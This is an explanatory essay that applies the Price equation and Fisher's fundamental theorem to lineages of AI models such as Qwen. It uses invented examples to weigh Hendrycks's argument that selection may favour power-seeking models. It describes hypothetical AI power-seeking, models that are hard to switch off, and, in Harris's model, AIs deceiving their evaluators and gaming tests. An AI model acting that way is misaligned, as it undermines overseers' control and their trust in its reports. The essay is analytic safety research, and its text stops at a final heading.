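# The Price equation and Fisher's theorem applied to populations of AI lineages

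## AI lineages and the conditions for selection among them

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when some kinds of members leave more successors than others and the successors resemble their predecessors. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not depend on genes, and some writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to AI models. They worry that models that gather more resources, access or influence than their tasks require may spread faster than models that do not. The average AI in use could then become more power-seeking without anyone wanting it.

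Two results from mathematical biology can be used to quantify selection among AI lineages. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parent and offspring. According to Fisher's fundamental theorem, selection raises average fitness at a rate set by the heritable variance in fitness. Applying either result to a population of AI models requires first deciding what counts as a parent, a generation and a trait.

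### Lineages, generations and shares

An AI lineage is a line of AI models linked by descent. A model descends from an earlier one if its developers built it from the earlier model, trained it on that model's output, or had that model design it. One example is Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. According to the *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Alibaba used Qwen2.5 to clean up text taken from PDF-like documents for Qwen3's training. It also had Qwen2.5 and two specialised versions, for mathematics and code, write trillions of tokens (word fragments) of new training text. Models in the same release can also descend from one another. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that Alibaba distilled the smaller Qwen3 models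 from larger ones, training them to reproduce the larger models' outputs.

Many outsiders then extend the Qwen family by downloading its publicly available weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and fine-tuning them, which means training the finished model further on a narrower task. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the resulting structure as a tree whose root is a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned and in which every other model has exactly one parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps such trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One tree, which starts from a model in IBM's Granite family, has 147 models over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, only two of which have children of their own.

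An AI model can have more than one parent, so descent does not always form a tree. Developers sometimes merge two models into one, and Qwen3 learned from several Qwen2.5 models. The boundaries between lineages are therefore partly a choice. An analyst can treat the whole Qwen family as one lineage or each fine-tune as its own, as long as the choice stays fixed throughout a calculation.

A generation is one step from a model to its successor, and the population is the set of all lineages under comparison. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that synchronised generations are mostly an idealisation, accurate for annual plants and many insects but not for humans. AI lineages are not synchronised either, because companies release each new model when it is ready. Any "per generation" figure for the whole population is therefore a simplification,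 and converting it to a yearly figure takes some care.

A lineage's population share is the fraction of all AI use, copies or compute that it holds at a given time. These three measures can differ greatly. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Qwen's share of newly published derivatives (fine-tunes and other adaptations) rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek leads when share is measured by the amount of text that models process. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, counted 14.37 trillion tokens for DeepSeek, 5.59 trillion for Qwen and 3.96 trillion for Llama.

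Part of the gap arises because downloads don't track use closely. Small models dominate Qwen's totals, automated software tests download the same files repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the count. Tokens or compute are probably better measures for a question about power-seeking, since a model can act only when it is running.

Fitness, written *w*, is the factor by which a lineage's amount of use, copies or compute grows in one generation. It is a growth rate and no verdict on quality. Lambert and Brand's monthly download figures for Qwen and for eight other leading open-model developers taken together give a rough illustration, if one lets the two months around the release of Qwen3.5 stand in for a generation:

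| | December 2025 | February 2026 | Growth factor *w* | Share of the total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 87.5 million | 153.6 million | 1.76 | 59% to 68% |
| Eight others | 61.3 million | 71.2 million | 1.16 | 41% to 32% |

The eight others grew by 16% and still lost share, because Qwen grew faster. (The new release probably flatters Qwen's figure somewhat.)

### What a power-seeking score measures

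The trait at issue is a model's power-seeking score, *z*. This is the measured rate, from 0 to 1, at which the model gains or keeps resources, access or influence beyond what its task allows. For example, if a model takes permissions it does not need in 12 of 100 test tasks that give it the chance, its *z* is 0.12. The score is a proxy, because the test tasks stand in for situations that matter more and that nobody can stage safely. A model may also behave differently once it is in use.

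A high score also does not imply a conscious wish for power. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the fullest statement of the evolutionary worry, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety likewise uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an entity's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. One of the paper's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without meaning any harm, drives its ant host to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and takes in the fluke.

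The rest of the argument uses three statistics, all of them averages in which each lineage counts in proportion to its share of the population. The mean of *z* is the average score. The variance measures spread. It is the average squared difference between a lineage's score and the mean, so it is zero if all lineages score the same. Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. For score and growth, it is the average product of a lineage's difference from the mean score and its difference from the mean growth factor. For example, if two lineages have equal shares, scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and growth factors of 1 and 2, the mean score is 0.2, the variance of the scores is 0.01, and the covariance of score and growth is 0.05. The covariance is positive because the higher-scoring lineage grew faster. It would be −0.05 if the growth factors were swapped and zero if they were equal.

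### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether selection can act on a population comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. The third principle requires fitness itself to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith observes that selection can change a population without this. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Later versions, including Lewontin's own, require only that the trait be heritable, so the conditions become variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

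Heritability, *h*, is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when each successor's score is plotted against its predecessor's. A slope of 1 means full resemblance and 0 means none.

Lewontin's conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin expressly allowed for cultural as well as genetic inheritance. The conditions also do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, in the download table, Qwen and the group of eight others both grew, and Qwen gained share because it grew faster.

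Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. On variation, he argues that there will be many AIs because people want different things from them. Armies will commission one sort of agent, companies will commission another, and individuals will adapt general models to their own needs. Groups of differing models also tend to make better decisions than a single model. This argument assumes that no single AI advances so far and so fast that it has no rivals. Hendrycks finds gradual proliferation more likely than that scenario, in which there would be effectively no population of lineages for selection to act on.

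Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, is easier to satisfy, since any resemblance above zero between models and their predecessors is enough. Developers copy models outright, modify old versions and train new systems to imitate earlier ones. Even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

There is some direct evidence for resemblance, though on a different sort of trait. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive data attached to models on Hugging Face, such as licence, language and task, and found that members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did. They also found that siblings were, on average, more alike than parent and child, which ordinary asexual inheritance with random mutation would not produce. The likely explanation is that developers who fine-tune a model tend to change it in the same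 direction, so its children differ from it in similar ways. Licences and language tags are very different traits from power-seeking, but the pattern shows that people can intentionally make an AI successor differ from its predecessor in a systematic way.

Hendrycks attributes differences in fitness to the market, where some models win more users and imitators than others. Accuracy and low cost help, but less welcome traits might too. A model that only appears useful can win adoption as well as one that is useful, and a model that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An agent that gains influence and resources may do better at its owner's goals, which would encourage the owner to keep it and others to copy it. Hendrycks also argues that constraints can put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get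 caught, so the second will sometimes win where the first cannot. Hendrycks offers no measurements of whether these traits raise fitness in practice.

### From conditions to quantities

Hendrycks argues that the conditions hold and concludes that evolution by natural selection is "assured", with only the intensity of the pressure in doubt. He expects the pressure to be intense if AIs adapt rapidly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is fierce. Anyone who thinks it will be negligible has to argue either that selection will not occur or that the pressure will be low because AIs will adapt slowly, there will be few different agents, and competition will be limited.

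Each of the three factors corresponds roughly to something measurable. Rapid adaptation means more generations per year or bigger changes in each generation. Having many varied AIs means a large variance in the trait of interest. Competition, if it rewards that trait, means that a given difference in the trait makes a larger difference to growth. Hendrycks gives no figures for any of these factors, although the claim is about amounts. "High" could therefore mean that the average power-seeking score would double in a year or that it would rise by a hundredth in a decade.

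Lewontin's three conditions can all hold without the average of a trait changing. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals vary in wealth. The richest have the most offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable, with a slope of 0.74. All three conditions hold, but the next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the last, because many of the offspring end up somewhat poorer than their parents, which cancels the effect of the rich having more offspring. The same could happen with AI if power-seeking models gained users faster while developers trained each successor to be a little less power-seeking than the model before it. Whether average power-seeking would rise, fall or stay the same depends on the relative size of the two effects, so calculating the change requires an equation with a term for each.

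The conditions for selection also leave its direction open. In an appendix, Hendrycks follows Godfrey-Smith in stating them more exactly, and restates the requirement of fitness differences as a covariance between the trait and the amount of information that individuals leave behind, which the trait must help cause. This covariance can be negative. If customers drop models that overstep their permissions, the same three conditions hold, but selection lowers the average score. Hendrycks partly concedes this in the appendix, noting that selfishness in the evolutionary sense need not mean power-seeking and that an agent that hoards power can lower its own fitness. So even if selection among AI lineages is assured, the claim that it favors power-seeking needs separate evidence.

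The causal clause matters too. Suppose the most capable models also happen to score highest on power-seeking, *z*, and users choose them purely for their capability. Average *z* would rise even though power-seeking did nothing to attract users. Godfrey-Smith classes such cases as correlated response rather than selection on the trait itself. The average rises either way, but the remedy might differ, because in a correlated response, separating power-seeking from capability would stop the rise.

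### Power as a means to other goals

A better-known argument for a similar worry is instrumental convergence, the idea proposed by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that some goals are useful for almost any other goal. An agent that wants to fetch coffee and one that wants to make paperclips both have to stay switched on, and resources, information and freedom of action help both. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the idea by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asking whether it would more likely than not choose the option that gives it more power. He concludes that the claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may be less predictive than its supporters hope, since many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. It is more predictive for agents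 with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Other philosophers are more doubtful. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but does not think power is among them, and David Thorstad argues that the existing formal proofs fall short of what their authors took them to show.

The argument for instrumental convergence does not depend on selection. It applies even to a single agent with no rivals, ancestors or descendants, provided that the agent has goals and plans sensibly for them. Selection among lineages requires many lineages, some inheritance and unequal growth, but it does not require goals or planning. Hendrycks draws this distinction by contrasting "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence.

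The two can still operate together, but they would affect the data differently. If capable planners tend towards power whatever their goals, *z* could rise from predecessor to successor in every lineage, even if all the lineages grew at the same rate. Selection alone would increase high-scoring lineages' share of the total while each lineage's own score stayed the same.

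## The Price equation, derived and applied to four AI lineages

The Price equation separates the effect of high-scoring lineages gaining share from the effect of scores changing between predecessor and successor. George Price published the first version in *Nature* in 1970 under the title "Selection and covariance". The paper dealt with gene frequencies, but its opening line presented the work as part of a mathematical treatment of "selection in general". Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that Robertson and Li had already published similar formulas for particular genetic models.

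Price added generality. His equation applies to any two collections of things, one earlier and one later, as long as someone can say which later items came from which earlier ones. In a manuscript, Price called a general account of selection "a theory waiting to be born". Frank found the manuscript among the papers of the biologist W. D. Hamilton and arranged its publication in 1995.

### The derivation

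For each lineage, let *q* be its current share of the population, *w* its growth factor and *z* its power-seeking score. Let *q′* be the share of the next generation that descends from that lineage, and *z′* the average score of those descendants. Σ means "add up over all lineages", so the mean score is Σ qz now and Σ q′z′ one generation later.

The analyst assigns the new share *q′* by descent, not resemblance. If a cautious model has a reckless successor, the successor's use still counts towards the cautious model's lineage. If developers merge two models, the analyst divides the merged model's use between its two parents.

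A lineage gains share only if it grows faster than average, so its new share is

q′ = q × w / mean w

The change in the mean score is the new mean minus the old one:

change in mean z = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

Now write each descendant's score as the old score plus a change, z′ = z + Δz, and collect the terms that contain *z*:

change in mean z = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′Δz

The split is already complete at this line. In the first sum, shares change while scores stay at their old values. In the second, scores change and the shares are the new ones. The remaining steps only put the two sums into statistical language. Substituting for *q′* in the first sum gives

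Σ (q′ − q)z = (Σ qwz − mean w × mean z) / mean w = Cov(w, z) / mean w

The last step holds because the average of the products minus the product of the averages is another way to calculate a covariance. The same substitution in the second sum gives

Σ q′Δz = Σ qwΔz / mean w = E(w × Δz) / mean w

where E stands for an average over lineages in proportion to their current shares. Adding the two results gives the Price equation:

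change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × Δz) / mean w

The first part is the selection term, *S*, which is the change that comes from some lineages growing faster than others. The second part is the transmission term, which is the average change from predecessor to successor, with fast-growing lineages counting for more. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the same two parts from a standard model of biological evolution, before turning to AI systems that design their own successors. It calls the second part the mutation term.

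"Transmission" is a slightly misleading name, because this term covers everything the selection term leaves out. For AI models, that includes safety training, a new architecture, an accident in fine-tuning and a deliberate decision to make an agent bolder. It also includes any selection within a lineage, such as users preferring one Qwen fine-tune to another when the whole Qwen family counts as one lineage. Applying the equation again within the family can separate out this selection.

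### Four invented lineages

Suppose four lineages, A to D, make up all AI use. The most widely used has the lowest power-seeking score, and the least used has the highest. The numbers are invented.

| Lineage | Share *q* | Score *z* | Growth factor *w* | *q* × *w* | New share *q′* | *q* × *w* × *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.321 | 0.036 |
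| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.196 | 0.044 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| All | 1 | mean 0.13 | mean 1.12 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.156 |

The covariance is 0.156 − 1.12 × 0.13 = 0.0104. Dividing by mean growth, 1.12, gives a selection term of 0.0093. If every successor scored the same as its predecessor, the average score would rise from 0.13 to about 0.139 in one generation. Lineage C lost a little share because it grew by 10%, less than the average of 12%.

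Now suppose developers make each successor score 0.01 lower than its predecessor, which is one fewer overstep in every 100 test tasks. The transmission term is then −0.01, and the total change is 0.0093 − 0.0100 = −0.0007. The average score falls slightly, even though the most power-seeking lineage grew fastest. If each successor instead scored 0.01 higher, the average would rise by 0.0193, about twice what selection alone would produce.

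So a small correction is enough to cancel selection here if developers repeat it in every generation. It might also be too small to notice, because distinguishing a score of 0.13 from 0.12 at the usual 95% standard takes more than 8,000 independent test tasks per model.

D's developers could cancel the selection term on their own by lowering their model's score by about 0.074, from 0.40 to roughly 0.33, because D's successors will hold 12.5% of all use.

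This form of the equation also assumes that every later model descends from one of the earlier ones. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended it to cover newcomers, and Frank gives a simplified version. If newcomers hold a fraction *p* of the next generation, the change in the mean is (1 − *p*) times the ordinary Price result, plus *p* times the gap between the newcomers' average score and the old mean. In a market this concentrated, a single newcomer can outweigh both of the original terms. Suppose a new company's model, unrelated to the other four, takes 10% of use and scores 0.30. Even with the 0.01 correction applied to the other four lineages, the newcomer adds 0.0170 to the average and the others together subtract only 0.0006, so the average rises by 0.0164.

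### The selection term as a product

A covariance is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by the spread of each, where spread means the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The selection term is therefore

S = correlation of w and z × spread of w × spread of z / mean w

In the example the correlation is 0.79, the spread of growth factors is 0.125 and the spread of scores is 0.105, so *S* = 0.79 × 0.125 × 0.105 / 1.12 = 0.0093.

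This form is useful because each factor is estimated from different evidence. Safety tests show how much scores vary, market data show how much growth varies, and estimating the correlation requires both. The form also lets an analyst put an upper limit on the effect of selection without knowing the correlation between power-seeking and success. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so with these spreads selection could move the average score by at most 0.0118 per generation in either direction.

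The factors can change together, though. If lineage D disappeared and the others kept their growth factors, the spread of scores would fall from 0.105 to 0.058, the correlation would fall from 0.79 to 0.44, and growth factors would vary less. The selection term would drop to 0.0020, much lower than the narrower spread of scores alone would make it.

Price's 1970 paper used a closely related form, in which the selection term is the slope of growth on score, multiplied by the variance of the scores and divided by mean growth. In the example, the variance is 0.0111 and the slope is 0.94, so a lineage that scores 0.1 higher tends to have a growth factor 0.094 higher. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, regards this as a symbolic form of Darwin's argument that selection needs variation in a trait and an association between that variation and fitness.

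As Gardner explains, the Price equation does not assume that the relationship between growth and score is linear. Only the linear part of the relationship affects the change in the average. In the table, B grew faster than C despite scoring half as high, and the four points don't lie on a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line, multiplied by the variance, still gives exactly the right selection term.

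According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told Hamilton in a letter of August 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. A covariance does mix the two, so a selection term of 0.0093 could come from a market that strongly rewards power-seeking but has few power-seeking models to choose from, or from one that rewards it weakly and has many. The product form separates the two parts, but much of the later dispute is about whether the slope measures "selection pressure".

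### The same form in learning algorithms

The product of a slope and a variance also turns up in machine learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to write one step of improvement as

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance on the quantity that is changing, and the metric determines how far a given force moves that quantity. In a population under selection, the metric is the variance of the trait, since selection cannot change the trait's average if all members have the same value. The bias term corresponds to transmission, the part of the change that does not come from changes in members' shares of the population.

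Most training methods adjust one set of parameters and have no population. Frank applies the Price equation to them by letting the population shrink around its mean, which turns the regression slope into a gradient, the local slope of performance. The variance then no longer supplies a metric, so the algorithm's designer has to provide one. Plain gradient descent uses a metric that weights every direction equally. Adam, a common method for training neural networks, builds its metric from earlier gradients and adds momentum, which Frank counts as bias.

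Two processes of this form run at the same time in AI lineages. Training changes the parameters inside each model, and customers and companies change each model's share. The lineage equation counts training's effect on a successor's score in the transmission term, even if the training itself closely resembles selection.

Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It follows from how one divides up a change, so it would hold whether power-seeking helped AI models in the market, hurt them or made no difference. The shared form is therefore not evidence that markets shape AI models in the way training does.

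### Identity and prediction

Critics of the Price equation accept its algebra but question whether anyone can learn anything from a statement that is true of any data. In 2012, Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the opponent, which is true but doesn't help a team win. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield had similarly warned that people using the equation can mistakenly think they have built a model of a system when they have only redescribed it.

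Gardner answers that the football advice is very useful to a child who does not know the aim of the game. On this view, the equation defines selection and was not meant to predict it. A fully general definition can show that two rival theories describe the same process, and Gardner credits the Price equation with doing this in a long dispute over whether altruism evolves through benefits to relatives or to groups.

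Frank, who called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, goes further and concedes that it solves no problem that other methods cannot. He values it because it makes visible some connections that other notations hide.

The concession matters for AI because Hendrycks's worry is a forecast. Frank's 2025 paper distinguishes three uses of the equation by what one knows at the start. In a descriptive use, one knows the shares before and after and calculates the growth factors from them, as with the Qwen download figures. In an inductive use, one tries to infer from such data what made some lineages grow. In a deductive use, one assumes the growth factors and calculates the new shares. The four-lineage example is deductive, so its result is only as reliable as the invented numbers in the table.

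A forecast requires growth factors that nobody has yet observed, a limitation biologists call dynamic insufficiency. It also applies outside biology. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to the complexity of songs, treating the people who influenced a singer as the singer's parents. The calculation uses only information already in hand, and the covariance might differ in the next cultural generation.

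Even if the four lineages kept the same scores and growth factors, the selection term would be 0.0103 in the second generation instead of 0.0093, because D would start with a larger share. Projecting further therefore requires a rule for how shares, scores and growth factors change. Frank replies that every method needs such a rule. Given the same assumptions, the Price equation and an ordinary population model support the same forecasts.

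### What the slope means

Van Veelen's more recent criticism is more specific and, for questions about AI, more damaging. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) shows that there is a family of Price-like equations, one for each statistical model of how a trait affects fitness. One fits a straight line, another adds a squared term, and so on. All of them are exact for any data, so exactness is not a reason to trust the coefficients in any one of them. The coefficients are meaningful only if the model matches the process that produced the data.

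Van Veelen simulated a population with 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values from 0 to 1. The expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of the trait value, so the true linear coefficient was 0 and the true squared coefficient was 1. The straight-line version of the equation gave a slope of 0.984. The version with a squared term gave a linear coefficient of 0.040 and a squared coefficient of 0.944, both close to the true values. Both versions balanced perfectly, but 0.984 would be badly wrong as an estimate of the trait's linear effect.

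A coefficient that changes when the population changes is a warning sign that the model is wrong. Suppose a lineage's growth factor is 1 + 2.5*z*², so that mild power-seeking brings almost no advantage and strong power-seeking brings a lot. With the shares and scores in the table, the slope of growth on score is 1.06. If D is withdrawn, the slope falls to 0.63, even though the rule relating growth to power-seeking is the same. A regulator who measured the slope before D arrived and used it to predict D's growth would greatly underestimate it.

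*The problem with the price equation* (2020), an earlier paper by van Veelen, puts the objection more bluntly, saying that the terms become meaningless when one allows any relationship between trait and fitness. That seems too strong for the selection term. Van Veelen's 2025 paper accepts that the simple slope always gets the direction of selection right, and Gardner is correct that slope times variance gives the right amount for the generation measured. The simple equation is therefore enough to find out how much of last year's change in average power-seeking came from shifting shares. Predicting what will happen next year, or after a new law, requires a slope that stays the same when the population changes, and van Veelen is right that the identity cannot provide one.

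### Chance and cause

Chance can also inflate the selection term, as the workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes. With only four lineages, one successful product launch accounts for the whole positive result. If D's use had stayed flat, with a growth factor of 1.0 instead of 1.4, the covariance would have been −0.0004 and the selection term very slightly negative. The usual theoretical remedy, which Gardner sets out, is to replace each lineage's actual growth with its expected growth, averaged over everything that might have happened. In practice, estimating expected growth requires many lineages, many generations or a good model of the market.

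Even a real association may be only a correlated response, with customers choosing D for its capability. Frank's 2012 paper shows how to separate such causes by adding a second trait to the regression. For capability, this gives

Cov(w, z) = a × Var(z) + b × Cov(capability, z)

where *a* is the slope of growth on power-seeking among equally capable models, and *b* is the slope of growth on capability among equally power-seeking ones. If customers care only about capability, *a* is zero and the whole 0.0104 comes through the second part. The separation works only for traits that someone has thought to measure, and four data points are far too few for it.

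Even the border between selection and transmission is partly a convention. Frank gives an alternative version that uses the successors' scores in the covariance and a plain average in the second term:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z′) / mean w + E(Δz)

If every successor scores 10% lower than its predecessor, the standard equation gives a selection term of 0.0093 and a transmission term of −0.0139. The alternative, which counts only the part of selection's effect that successors inherit, gives 0.0084 and −0.0130. Both pairs add up to −0.0046. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the alternative because fitness then appears in only one term, while Frank sees uses for both versions. The choice makes little difference here, but it would make a large one if successors barely resembled their predecessors, so anyone who attributes a given portion of a change to selection should specify which version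 they used.

In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) compares the Price equation with a method economists use to study pay gaps. The method splits the difference in average pay between two groups into a part attributed to differences in a factor such as education and a part attributed to different pay for the same education. The Price equation uses essentially the same algebra. Frank argues that in both cases the split gives no information about causes until someone specifies a counterfactual, meaning what would have stayed the same if one factor had changed.

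Treating the selection term as the effect of selection assumes that each AI lineage would have grown just as fast if its developers had left its score alone. That is sometimes plausible. But suppose D's developers made its successor less power-seeking, and companies that had been wary of D adopted the successor for that reason. Much of D's growth would then be a result of the correction, but the equation would count it in the selection term, as raising the average score.

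## What Fisher's theorem says about speed

The Price equation works for any measurable trait, including growth. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and population genetics, had already singled out growth in 1930. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" equates the rate at which a population's fitness increases with the population's genetic variance in fitness. The theorem gives the speed at which average growth rises, but finding how fast power-seeking increases takes another step.

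### Growth as the trait

To obtain the theorem, put the growth factor *w* in place of the score *z* in the Price equation. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

change in mean w = Var(w) / mean w + E(w × Δw) / mean w

If every successor grows exactly as fast as its predecessor, Δw is zero and the second part disappears. In the four-lineage example, the variance of the growth factors is 0.0156 and their mean is 1.12, so the mean rises by 0.0156 / 1.12 = 0.0139 in one generation, from 1.12 to about 1.134. Averaging the old growth factors over the new shares gives the same answer.

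A variance cannot be negative, so mean growth never falls under these conditions. Harris notes that mean growth rises until only the fastest-growing type remains. Fisher worked in continuous time, where the division by mean *w* drops out. The mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens gave the version for separate generations much later, in 1989.

Fisher's statement refers to "genetic" variance because only differences in growth that pass to offspring can raise the next generation's average. A lineage that grew quickly because of a one-off promotion adds to the variance of *w*, but its successor will not grow faster as a result. If successors kept only half of their predecessors' difference from average growth, the average would rise by 0.0070 instead of 0.0139.

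### What Fisher meant

For about forty years most geneticists took Fisher to be describing the total change in mean fitness. On that reading the theorem holds only under special conditions, and many of them concluded that he had made a mistake. George Price argued in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (1972) that Fisher had meant only part of the change and had explained himself very badly.

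On this reading, Fisher divided the change in mean fitness into two parts. He attributed the first to natural selection: the change that comes from genes becoming more or less common, with each gene's average effect on fitness held at its present value. The second comes from changes in the average effects themselves. He attributed these to the environment, which for him included climate, crowding, other species and even interactions between genes. The theorem covers only the first part. Frank's 2026 paper likewise restates it as a change in frequencies with the regression coefficients held constant. For AI lineages, this means letting the shares change while each lineage keeps its current growth factor.

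A worsening environment can therefore cancel the increase or reverse it. Suppose demand for AI falls and every lineage's growth factor drops by 0.03. Selection still contributes 0.0139, but mean growth falls from 1.12 to 1.104. Something like this must happen most of the time in nature because, as Price points out, a species whose mean fitness stayed well above replacement would overwhelm the earth, and one whose mean fitness stayed well below it would die out.

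Price was disappointed by what he had recovered. He judged the theorem correct but less important than Fisher had believed, because the standard of fitness changes from moment to moment, so constant improvement by that standard need not accumulate. Ewens accepted Price's reading and was also unimpressed. Crow (2002), in *Here's to Fisher, Additive Genetic Variance, and the Fundamental Theorem*, held that Fisher's wording is not exact and so does not count as a theorem, though it expresses a great deal of evolutionary meaning in a simple statement.

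Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher by arguing that the theorem was meant to separate selection from everything else. One of his simulations follows a gene with two variants in a population of fixed size, so mean fitness must equal 1 every year. The favoured variant goes from 40% to 58.5% in five years. Fisher's partial change in mean fitness is positive throughout, at about 0.01 a year, but the total change is zero, so someone tracking only mean fitness would miss the selection.

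That case could easily arise with AI, because chips and electricity are limited. Suppose total AI use cannot grow, and the shortage divides every growth factor in the example by 1.12. Lineage A now shrinks by 11%, D grows by 25%, and the mean growth factor is 1. The new shares are the same as they were without the shortage, and the selection term for power-seeking is still 0.0093, because it depends only on growth relative to the average. So a compute shortage that affected all lineages equally would not slow selection among them.

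### Fitness that depends on the other lineages

Fixed growth factors poorly describe a market in which one product's sales depend on its rivals. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) allows each type's growth rate to be any continuous function of the populations of all the types. The change in mean fitness then has two parts. The part from shifting shares always equals the variance in fitness. The part from changing growth rates can be positive or negative, so mean fitness can fall.

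In this general case, the variance in fitness still measures how fast the population's make-up is changing. Baez calculates that speed by squaring each type's rate of change in share, dividing by the share, adding the results and taking the square root. The variance is the square of this speed. A one-generation version works for the four lineages, whose shares change by −0.043, +0.021, −0.004 and +0.025. Squaring these changes, dividing each square by the lineage's old share and adding the results gives 0.0124, which is the variance of the growth factors divided by the square of their mean.

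The sum of squares is a form of Fisher information, a statistical measure Fisher introduced in the 1920s for other purposes. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) had already equated the change in fitness due to selection with such a quantity. Unequal growth guarantees turnover, which may or may not be an improvement.

In slides on the same result, Baez illustrates this with the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three colours. Orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange. In a model of this contest, the three colours' shares of the population can keep changing indefinitely, and mean fitness sometimes falls. The fitness of AI agents that trade or negotiate against one another could conceivably work the same way, with each strategy doing well until its counter-strategy becomes common.

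### From growth to power-seeking

The result that involves power-seeking is the "secondary theorem" of natural selection, which the geneticist Alan Robertson published in 1966. As *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) presents it, selection changes a trait's average at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with fitness. For AI lineages, this rate is the selection term of the Price equation, Cov(w, z) / mean w, which is 0.0093 in the example.

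Robertson's own version counts only the heritable part of the trait. Frank connects it with the breeder's equation, which predicts the response to selective breeding as the strength of selection multiplied by heritability. If successors kept only half of their predecessors' difference from the average score, the average would rise by 0.0046 instead of 0.0093.

Fisher's quantity and Robertson's are related by a formula in *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013):

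S = slope of z on w × Var(w) / mean w

The slope here is how much score tends to rise per unit of growth (the earlier slope of 0.94 was for growth per unit of score). In the example it is 0.0104 / 0.0156, or two thirds, and multiplying it by Fisher's 0.0139 gives 0.0093. Fisher's theorem gives only the 0.0139, not the slope.

The slope could have any value. For example, subtracting each score from 0.45 while keeping the four growth factors and shares the same gives A a score of 0.40 and D a score of 0.05. The spread of scores is unchanged and mean growth still rises by 0.0139, but average power-seeking now falls by 0.0093.

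This affects the step in Hendrycks's argument where he explains why AI agents will vary and cites Fisher for the claim that the rate of adaptation is directly proportional to variation. That is fair if "variation" means heritable variance in growth and "adaptation" means the part of the rise in fitness that selection causes. But the surrounding discussion is about variety in a much looser sense, such as different seeds in a field, a diversified portfolio, or agents that specialise in different jobs. A thousand agents with different purposes add nothing to Fisher's variance if use of them all grows at the same rate, while two nearly identical agents can add a lot if one has a better distribution deal.

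Hendrycks also uses the theorem to support the idea that varied populations cope better with changing conditions. The idea may well be true, but the theorem cannot support it, because Fisher's partial change holds conditions fixed.

The more important gap is the slope. Fisher's theorem supports the claim that a population of AIs with very unequal growth will change quickly. Concluding that it will change towards power-seeking also requires showing that faster-growing lineages score higher on it. Hendrycks argues for this separately, on the ground that influence and resources help an agent succeed, and the conclusion about direction depends entirely on that argument.

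Harris explicitly builds the corresponding assumption into a model of deception. Each AI's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its human evaluators. If fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has at least some minimum chance of leaving a successor that copies itself unchanged from then on, both parts rise to their highest reachable levels. Deception rises because it adds to fitness in the model. If an automatic test that deceiving humans could not influence decided which AIs to copy, selection could still raise fitness without favouring that kind of deception, although AIs might still game the test.

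### A ceiling on the speed of selection

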